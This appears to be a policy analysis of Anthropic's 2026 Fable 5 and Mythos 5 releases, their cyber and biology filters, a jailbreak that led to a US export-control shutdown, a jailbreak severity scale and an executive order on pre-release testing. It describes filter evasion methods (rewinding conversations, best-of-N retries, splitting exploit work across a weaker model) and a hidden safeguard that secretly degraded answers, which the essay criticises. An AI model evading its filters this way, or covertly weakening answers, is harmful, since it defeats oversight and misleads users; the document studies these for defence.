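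The best defence of this order is that some repairs protect many people outside the organisation that makes them. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, users in countries with no Glasswing partner benefit as soon as they install the update. Giving the model early to a small shop's security adviser would have helped far fewer people and created another account to protect. The argument is weaker for a bank that uses the model on private systems, because nobody outside the bank and its customers gains much.

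The project served small maintainers unevenly. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations at the launch and invited maintainers to apply for access, but many experienced the project mainly as a stream of bug reports. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, which Anthropic added in August. The credits cover computation but not the time volunteers spend reading reports.

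Anthropic also offers a free scanner, announced in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Maintainers choose whether to join, and they assess the results themselves. This gives them more control, but it also moves checking from Anthropic's contractors to people who are already overworked. Help with writing and testing patches would relieve them more directly, and Anthropic has said it wants to shift its support towards that work.

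Independent researchers had a different complaint, that they couldn't test Anthropic's claims without the model or the details of its findings. Schneier called the company's request for trust "a big problem". Part of the secrecy is justified, since publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Anthropic publishes a cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, of each finding so that outsiders can later check that it hasn't altered the details. Six months after the first partners began, individuals can now apply themselves for Defense Access, which lets approved researchers test current Mythos models.

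Foreign governments have less reason to be satisfied. The June expansion gave access to users outside the United States, and Anthropic says it wants to go much further. But Anthropic also argued in its launch announcement that the US and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI, so it partly intended to serve them first. The US government's role in reviewing the highest tier will make it hard to present the programme as neutral to countries outside that group.

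In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body of public and private organisations might eventually be best placed to do such work. Such a body would address the complaint about kingmakers better than another round of admissions would, if it could choose members and hear appeals without Anthropic's consent.

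## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one neural network released as two systems

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began selling one neural network as two products. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had extra filters. Claude Mythos 5 lacked some of those filters and went only to vetted organisations, beginning with the members of Project Glasswing. Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to offer the abilities of Mythos Preview to all its users once its safeguards were strong enough, and it now thought they were.

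The two products have identical weights and differ only in the parts around the model, but those parts matter a great deal. In Anthropic's test on known flaws in an older version of Firefox, the model wrote a working attack in 221 of 250 attempts with its safeguards off. Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in place of Fable 5 when a filter flags a request, succeeded in 22.

Anthropic added the cyber filters even though Mythos 5 fell into the lower of the two cyberattack risk tiers in the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes how Anthropic meets its legal duties. As with Mythos Preview, the public's protection depended more on the company's judgement than on its written thresholds.

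The model came closer to a threshold in biology. The filters on Opus 4 had blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons, and Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough. Its strongest evidence came from an exercise with six biologists, three of whom specialised in plant diseases. Each worked with an AI expert and had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the three non-specialists' teams beat all the specialists' teams. Six teams are too few to settle much, but the result is directly relevant to Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, which depends on whether a model can replace scarce experts. The company concluded that Mythos 5 did not reach the threshold, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

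### Separate exemptions for separate dangers

Fable 5's new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic planned three configurations at launch.

| Subject | Fable 5, open to everyone | Mythos 5 for cyber defenders | Version for approved biologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8 | Filters lifted | Same filters as Fable 5 |
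| Biology and chemistry | Most requests go to Opus 4.8 | Same filters as Fable 5 | Filters lifted |
| Distillation | Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8 | No announced exemption | No announced exemption |

Each exemption applies to a particular field. A power company's security team can get help with attack code, but its questions about biological viruses still go to Opus 4.8. A vaccine researcher can get help with viruses, but requests for attack code still go to Opus 4.8. This limits what a thief can do with one stolen account. It also means that the name "Mythos 5" covers more than one configuration. Anthropic's launch announcement described the biologists' version both as Mythos 5 and as Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards.

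The cyber and biology filters exist because of what the model can do. Anthropic justifies the distillation filter by arguing that someone who copied near-frontier abilities could release them without safeguards. This is plausible, but the filter also protects Anthropic's business. Distillation is hard to spot in a single request, because the copier may ask thousands of ordinary questions from thousands of fake accounts. In September Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from editing Claude's earlier messages while keeping the record of its reasoning, a technique copiers had used to extract that reasoning.

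### From a flag to the fallback

Fable 5's cyber filter follows the staged design that Anthropic had developed for its biology filters. The response to a flagged request depends on how the request arrived. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers and a notice tells the user about the switch. Outside software that connects through the API receives only the reason for the block by default, but its developer can have Opus 4.8 answer instead. If a question about how a bacterium resists antibiotics were flagged, a student using the app would still get an answer, while a hospital's own software might show an error message.

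Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's next most capable model, so falling back to it is usually much better for the user than a refusal. The fallback doesn't remove the danger, but it limits people to the help they could already get from Opus 4.8, which is why Anthropic argues that Fable 5 adds nothing to the cyber risk.

That argument depends on the filters catching an attack in time. On ExploitBench, which tests a model's ability to write attacks on part of the Chrome browser, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 made no progress on the cyber tasks in its launch tests, but those tests didn't involve any attempt to evade the filters.

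### What the launch figures measure

Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. This is good evidence that most customers would rarely notice the filters. The figure doesn't measure the filters' accuracy, because Anthropic didn't say how many of the flagged requests were harmless or how many harmful ones got through. Fallbacks could also be concentrated among a small group of users. If biologists accounted for 2% of sessions and all of their sessions involved a fallback, the overall figure could still be below 5%.

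Anthropic also announced that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. According to the system card, testers spent those hours attacking Opus 4.8, fitted with the same classifier and a similar probe. They made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on a single task. Anthropic estimated the hours from the number of attempts. A private contest on Fable 5 received only 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. Real attackers could automate their attacks through the API and rewind a conversation after a block, but the testers could do neither. The bounty is therefore fairly good evidence that a person typing prompts by hand would struggle, but much weaker evidence that a team with its own software would.

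Anthropic's internal test came closer to that situation. An automated attacker that could rewind the conversation got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short attack tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its default safeguards. Many of these tasks were simple, so the 5% may overstate the danger.

Experts at the UK's AISI got further than the bounty hunters. Within a few hours they had a jailbreak that produced answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days they could sometimes get Fable 5 through several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably make it finish a long one. They were still working on this when Fable 5 went on sale, so we don't know how long it would have taken them. AISI warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had to adapt its methods during a short testing period.

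Anthropic expected the filters to hold for several days against continuous attack by top experts, and planned to repair them quickly if someone published a universal jailbreak. Within weeks it had to make a repair, after a jailbreak prompted the US government to impose export controls that took Fable 5 offline. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model returned with a classifier that blocked the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases.

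### What the filters cost legitimate users

Some of the burden on legitimate users comes from mistakes, such as flagging a patient's question about a medicine. The rest comes from the rules themselves, because Anthropic deliberately sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 so that it could release Fable 5 sooner. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help a researcher whose question the rules cover.

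How much biologists lost depends on how much worse Opus 4.8 is than the new model. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's own scientists preferred the new model's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus models about 80% of the time. The loss is substantial for someone who needs ideas, but probably small for someone who needs a textbook explanation.

How much security workers lose depends on the task. Opus 4.8 was far worse than Mythos 5 at turning Firefox flaws into working attacks, but on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws from a description, it succeeded in 78.1% of cases, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. Defenders who only have to confirm that a flaw exists therefore lose much less than those who must show what an attacker could do with it. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between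 AI models, says his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interruptions.

Anthropic loosened the filters when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. *Made with Fable 5.1* promises Claude Code users about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. It describes the change as a reduction in false positives, but part of the drop comes from a new rule that lets Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, which Anthropic had previously meant to block. The model is still not allowed to search compiled programs for them, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code. The Opus models still handle exploit writing and penetration testing.

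Biology researchers gained less, because their questions still go to an Opus model after the August update. Scientists can apply to the new Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. The program gives vetted professionals access to Mythos 5.1 for biological research and leaves the other safeguards in place. In September, only certain US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1.

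### Thirty days of stored conversations

Along with the filters, Anthropic introduced a rule that it would keep all prompts and answers from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including those sent through other companies' cloud services. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations, but the rule affected businesses that had chosen zero data retention. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* points out that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements.

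The safety argument for storing traffic is strong because some attacks, like the 2025 espionage campaign, show up only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives another example, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. Stored traffic also helps reveal a stolen login, since the thief will probably use the account differently from its owner.

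By default, no Anthropic employee can read the data. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and Anthropic records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless it has flagged the material or is legally required to keep it.

Many businesses accepted the reasoning, but the rule still caused them problems. Strict rules govern who may see a law firm's privileged documents or a drug company's safety reports. Anthropic's reviewers are outsiders, so their good conduct doesn't solve this problem. Keeping data also creates a risk that it could leak or that a court could demand it.

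In September Anthropic offered a compromise. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which a business can keep the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software still looks for misuse in traffic stored over a period of time, but it sends warnings to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

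This answers most of the privacy objection. It should also work well when the customer is the victim, for instance when a thief uses a bank's login. It offers less protection if the people who receive the warnings are misusing the model themselves.

The new system was due to be phased in from the autumn, and until then eligible customers may use Fable for internal business with no retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends this option to Fable 5.2, which came out in November. The immediate filters still apply to these customers, but Anthropic has temporarily given up the longer-term monitoring that it considered necessary in June. The risk may be small if Anthropic chooses the customers carefully, but the exception fits poorly with the reason it gave for overriding everyone's contracts.

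### The safeguard that users couldn't see

At launch Fable 5 had one more safeguard, meant to stop people from using it to build frontier AI models. It covered work such as designing AI chips and building the software that trains very large models. Anthropic said it worried about speeding up developers who might release equally dangerous systems with weaker protection. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, so here too safety and commercial interest both favored the restriction.

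When this safeguard detected such work, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the answer less useful and didn't tell the user. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed the practice in the system card, which is more than 300 pages long, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A customer who had read the card would know that the safeguard existed, but not whether it had altered a particular answer.

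Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours. By 11 June it had announced that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, and a spokesperson told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize". In an explanation that Willison reproduces, Anthropic said that people can probe a visible filter by trial and error, so it needs to be robust, which takes time to build. It said a hidden filter can be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests. Willison thought Anthropic should have dropped this category of restrictions entirely.

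The engineering explanation is sound, but it doesn't justify secretly giving people bad answers. Users may rely on a secretly weakened answer, which can harm them far more than losing some time to a visible refusal. An engineer could spend days looking for a mistake in her own code, and a researcher comparing models could publish a wrong score. The harm also extends well beyond the 0.03%, because nobody else could be sure their answers weren't weakened too.

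A company should therefore tell users at the time whenever it deliberately replaces or weakens an answer. It needn't reveal what triggered the filter. It can also monitor a suspicious account without announcing it, because monitoring doesn't change an answer that someone may depend on. The rule can't cover every limit on a model, because training affects all of its answers and developers often can't tell how it affected a particular one. But they can tell when a separate safeguard has changed an answer. Telling users may mean that the filter has to catch more harmless requests, which is reasonable if those users know to take their questions elsewhere.

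### Naming the system behind a score

Anthropic has kept the two-product arrangement through two more releases. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one underlying model, with strong cyber and biology safeguards on Fable and expanded verification programmes for organisations that want Mythos. Customers can now choose the right product fairly easily, but the test results are harder to interpret.

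Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have identical weights, but Mythos scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, and Fable scored 55.8%. Anthropic tested Fable with its normal safeguards on. When a task triggered them, Opus 4.8 completed it if it was a cybersecurity task and Opus 5 completed it if it was a biology task, so Fable's score can include other models' work. The same table also reports results for OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, on which Anthropic instead gave Fable zero for every task that triggered the safeguards.

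Even the system prompt can change a safety score considerably. Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 a set of harmful requests with the production filters off. Without a system prompt, 94.67% of the answers were harmless. With the prompt from Anthropic's chat app, 99.53% were, so harmful answers fell from about 5.3% to 0.5%. Anthropic labels both results "Fable 5.1", which is also its name for the product with all filters on.

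An attacker can also add parts that the developer didn't test. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and never got a complete working exploit from it alone. But in four sessions, its testers succeeded by giving Fable 5.1 innocent-looking pieces of the job and using a weaker model for the crucial steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided. If so, Fable 5.1 added little to the danger, but checking this would require running the weaker model by itself.

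A published score or risk finding should therefore name the exact configuration tested: the weights, the filters and their date, the system prompt, any tools and any fallback model. This matters most for the most serious risks. Anthropic judged that Fable 5's biology filters significantly reduced the danger of new weapons, but it also thought that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching the unfiltered abilities, such as by stealing the weights. Tests of Fable 5 would provide very little evidence of what the stolen model could do.

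## The export-control order that took Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreigners, so it turned both models off for everyone. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a stricter filter.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

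Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its cyber filters. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the finding on 11 June during a White House call about something else. An earlier story in Fortune (2026) left open whether the White House had asked Amazon to run the test. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

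Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing only a "national security threat". The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

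Senior technical staff from Anthropic went to the Commerce Department on 15 June to negotiate. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempted certain trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his letter of 30 June, which withdrew the requirement for both models after 18 days. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic and the government were still discussing when the remaining Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5.

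### How using a chatbot can count as an export

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad. It can also apply when nothing crosses a border. If an American company shows controlled technical information to a foreign engineer in its California office, the law can treat this as an export to the engineer's country, known as a "deemed export".

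Such a rule could plausibly cover a copy of a model's weights, and a January 2025 rule did, although the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. But a Fable 5 user in Canada never receives the weights, only text from Anthropic's servers.

Lutnick's order treated this remote access as a "release" of controlled technology. This was new, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

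The order is easier to defend if the concern is the model's answers, because working attack code sent to a foreign user could itself be sensitive technology. Mayer Brown considers this a possible narrow reading of the order. However, the licence requirement applied to every use of the models, including harmless ones such as translating a menu.

Lutnick imposed the requirement through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. This one covered every foreign person in the world. Lutnick cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and another to require licences where an item might reach foreign military intelligence. He named China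 and Russia among the countries of concern, according to a Reuters story in Dawn. Concern about those two countries could justify keeping the models from their agencies, but it is a weak reason to require a licence for a Canadian civilian.

### Checking nationality

The order left Americans free to use both models. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to separate them from everyone else within hours, and the information it normally holds doesn't allow this. An internet or billing address shows roughly where someone is, which is enough to block a country but not to distinguish a German living in Texas from a neighbour born there. Even a passport may not be enough, because American export rules don't count a permanent resident as a foreign person.

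Business customers make the problem harder because a company may connect Fable 5 to software that thousands of its own customers use, and Anthropic may know nothing about those customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises both developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to check users' nationality.

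Anthropic can check identity documents for a limited programme, as it now does for individual cyber defenders. Checking everyone's documents would create a large store of sensitive records, and a foreign intelligence service could still borrow or steal an American's account. Nationality checks would therefore burden ordinary users considerably and offer limited protection against the spies the order was meant to stop.

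### What the bypass had exposed

Officials feared that the bypass had given the public access to Mythos-level hacking abilities. Their fear was understandable, since Anthropic itself had called those abilities too dangerous for general release. One official told Axios that the administration didn't view other models as national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos.

Anthropic denied that the bypass had exposed anything of the kind. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published on the evening of the order, described a small number of minor, previously known flaws that other public models could find without a bypass. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. It also disclosed that Fable 5 had written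 code demonstrating how to exploit one of them, which the first statement had not mentioned. All eight other models that Anthropic tried on this task, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions normal defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

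On this evidence, Anthropic was probably right about what Amazon had found. If a Chinese model could produce the same demonstration, cutting foreigners off from Fable 5 did nothing to stop Chinese intelligence from producing it too. But the comparison covers only the flaws in the report, so it can't show whether someone could have used the same technique to find flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique revealed no unique abilities, but it had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion.

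Anthropic also argued that the bypass was minor because it got only into the filters' "safety margin", the many probably harmless requests that the filters deliberately block to ensure that they catch the dangerous ones. That description fits the search for simple flaws better than it fits the exploit code. A few days later, Anthropic published a list of what the filters should block that put exploit development in the high-risk group. The demonstration was minor mainly because other models could already write the exploit code.

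The government objected partly to Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with officials' thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. A short voluntary pause might have been wise while both sides compared the bypass with what other models could do. But pausing after every bypass would be a poor general rule, because every developer's filters have some narrow weakness and a rival could stop a launch by finding one.

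### A filter for one technique

To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the behaviour described in Amazon's report and pass such requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the information obtained may be too vague to help an attacker.

The 99% figure is the block rate for one known technique, and it gives almost no information about other techniques. It also applies to single attempts, and attackers can retry. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The true chance may be much lower, because real attempts aren't independent and repeated flags could draw attention to the account.

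Broader tests provide better evidence about other techniques. In late July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported a comparison by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI in which the safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while testers broke those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each.

The repair made Fable 5 less useful for programming. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure. The filters could also interrupt other work. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in a security newsletter, describes how Fable 5 switched the article's writer to Opus 4.8 after a request for recent literature on jailbreaks. Programmers did not get looser filters until Fable 5.1 in September.

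A company in Anthropic's position has good reason to block too many requests, because one missed jailbreak could take its product offline again, while thousands of false alarms would mostly affect its users. Officials who demand a high blocking rate for a reported technique should therefore also ask how many harmless requests the new filter blocks.

### A scale for jailbreaks

During the dispute, officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic set out to create one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. At the start of July, it published an early draft that scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

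| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already do the same with other tools | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
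| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The sum of the four scores determines the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level. CJS-0 is informational, CJS-1 low, CJS-2 medium, CJS-3 high and CJS-4 critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Assessors may raise the calculated level, for instance if the jailbreak has already revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it.

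The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a common piece of logging software. If a jailbroken model had found it in December 2021, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw today, the capability gain would be zero, because every security scanner already detects it, and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an example at the other end of the scale, rated CJS-4, in which a publicly shared prompt disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

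By the same rule, Amazon's bypass would rate CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. This makes sense as a measure of added danger, but it also suits the company that led the drafting. A jailbreak's score would fall if a careless competitor released an equally capable model without filters, even though nobody would be safer. A rating can also rise as soon as a secret technique leaks, so officials would need to know when it was last calculated.

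Resilient Cyber's main criticism is that the four criteria leave out where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, has had the same problem. Organisations used its scores to decide what to fix first, although a basic score doesn't show whether attackers can reach a flaw or are exploiting it. Resilient Cyber also argues that companies shouldn't control the scale that rates their own products. It would prefer the work to be merged with an existing project at OWASP, a nonprofit for software security, but its writer is a founding member of that project.

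A shared severity scale doesn't oblige anyone to act on a rating. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave draws on experience at FAR.AI to complain that developers dispute how severe a finding is, set their own repair schedules and don't guarantee that they will act. Anthropic has promised to work immediately on the most severe jailbreaks and to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. But Anthropic itself confirms how severe a jailbreak is, so Gleave's objection largely stands.

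In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system, modelled on CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria closely resemble the first three in Anthropic's draft. An industry body can get more companies to use a common scale, but it doesn't give outsiders control over that scale.

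### The order as a way of governing

The order took Fable 5 offline less than five hours after Anthropic received it, faster than any court case or new regulation could have. That speed would matter a great deal if a bypass really had given the public Mythos-level abilities. Officials could also reasonably keep the bypass technique secret.

The order was a poor match for the problem, a reported fault in a filter on Fable 5. Mythos 5 partners already had the model with fewer cyber safeguards, so the discovery that Fable 5's filter could be bypassed gave no new reason to cut them off. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the shutdown weakened the cyber capabilities of allies who had relied on the models. Commerce could have tried to get Anthropic to send all of Fable 5's code-related requests to Opus 4.8 until the filter was repaired.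 Programmers would have lost the better model for two weeks, but everyone else could have kept it.

The stated reason for singling out these models was their frontier capability, but the evidence that prompted the order concerned something much weaker models could do. Comparing the models would have shown this, and Anthropic says it told officials so on the day. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, later told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. According to S&P Global (2026), he said such assessments were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic reports that researchers from the same centre tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts thought well of the filters that the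 order had treated as inadequate.

Anthropic couldn't respond properly to the government's reasons because the letter didn't give specific ones. The government didn't publish the order, so other developers couldn't tell what would bring them a similar letter. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, whether other models had the same ability, and who would decide when to lift the order. A company facing a shutdown should get answers to these four questions on the first day, in confidence if necessary.

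There was also no quick, independent way to appeal. Anthropic could apply for a licence or negotiate with the department that had issued the order. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) notes. The lawsuit therefore produced no ruling on whether remote use of a model is an export.

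An emergency power could be just as fast and avoid most of these faults. The government would show the company its evidence privately, limit the order to the faulty part where possible, and let the order expire within days unless an independent reviewer extended it. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the law sets out a fair and transparent process.

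In July Kessler defended the lack of a review by other government agencies, saying the law didn't require one for such letters. He also told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary route for new models that President Trump set out in a 2 June executive order. Developers that saw Fable 5 go offline within a day are unlikely to consider that route entirely voluntary.

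## Executive Order 14409: government review before release

The voluntary route that Kessler mentioned comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department cut off access to Fable 5. Under the order, AI developers can let federal agencies test their most capable models for hacking ability before other organisations get them.

Government testing before release predated the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give a federal standards agency early access to major models. On 5 May, according to the consulting firm EY, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced similar agreements with several developers. The new order gave the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications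 and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

An earlier draft of the order would have given the government 90 days with each model. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that Trump put off signing it after objections from industry, including the venture capitalist David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Trump told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Fortune (2026). The signed version allows up to 30 days. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 84 days after Fable 5, so a 90-day review would have lasted longer than the gap between the two releases.

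### What the order provides

The official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a process with these steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials, using classified tests of the model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold for the results.
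3. If the model qualifies, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who use the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before the partners get the model, and the order sets no minimum period between their access and the public's. That later period probably does more for security than a month of testing at the NSA, because partners can use it to begin repairing software, such as a hospital's. Trump also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. If officials do this well, smaller organisations could share the kind of early access that went mostly to large companies under Project Glasswing.

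The order attaches no automatic consequences to a high test score. It gives officials no new power to block a release and doesn't require a covered model to have any particular filter. Section 3 also states that none of its provisions authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

Developers get little legal protection in return for taking part. The order mentions confidentiality and intellectual property, but under a closing clause it creates no rights enforceable against the government. If a model leaked from a government server, its developer would need some other legal basis for a claim. The law firm Ropes & Gray advised companies to scrutinise the detailed terms before joining. The Congressional Research Service was more concerned about major developers that decline to join, because a voluntary scheme would not cover them.

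### A bare model or a deployed system

The order refers to "models" throughout and doesn't specify which filters or other controls should be in place during a test. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, so a test of the model alone would give the same result for both, while a test of the two products would show that Mythos 5 is far more useful to an attacker. Because the tests are classified, outsiders can't tell which kind the NSA runs.

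The order's wording suggests a test of the bare model. The threshold depends on what a model can do, and developers can submit a model that is still under development, before they have finished its filters. This is the right test for deciding which models need attention, because filters can fail and anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters.

Testing a model without its safeguards shows what it can do only if the evaluators also give it good tools. *The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional story by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation about how its own proposals might work, illustrates the problem. In the story, government evaluators test a company's model this way, using software tools that the company's own testers lack. They get much further on hacking tasks than the company did and find that the model has crossed a threshold the company thought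 it had narrowly missed. In reality, weak tools could lead the NSA to clear a model that a well-funded attacker could make dangerous.

Even a very good test of the bare model can't show whether the public product is safe enough to release. Officials would also have to attack the finished product, with its filters, fallback model and account rules in place. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation did something similar in June, when it tested the old and new safeguards on Fable 5. The NSA could use tests of the bare model to decide which models to examine closely, and the center could use tests of the finished product to advise on who should get each model. Officials would need to repeat the product tests whenever a company substantially changed its filters.

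Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) proposed a different remedy in May, before Trump signed the order. The group argued that the government should select developers for review, rather than individual models, because today's capabilities come from a baseline model, scaffolding and computing power together. This would help when a company gives an old model a much better scaffold, a change that might never prompt a request for a new designation under the order. Officials would still have to decide which of a large developer's many products to review.

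### What officials did with it

OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 a limited release at the administration's request. This loosely fits the order, under which selected partners would get a model first. The order doesn't specify how long a limited release should last or what a developer must do to end it. A company could lawfully refuse such a request, though the June export order had made refusal look riskier.

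On 17 July CNBC cited two anonymous people who said the administration was dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House responded that participation was voluntary.

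Both accounts could be accurate, since a company may join freely and then lose control of its list of partners. The order itself provides for joint selection, and the anonymous sources add the claim that officials had the final say. Published documents partly support this. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June letter exempted only certain trusted organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and under its programme rules, Anthropic reviews applicants for the highest tier jointly with the government. Neither document establishes that officials approved every partner of both companies.

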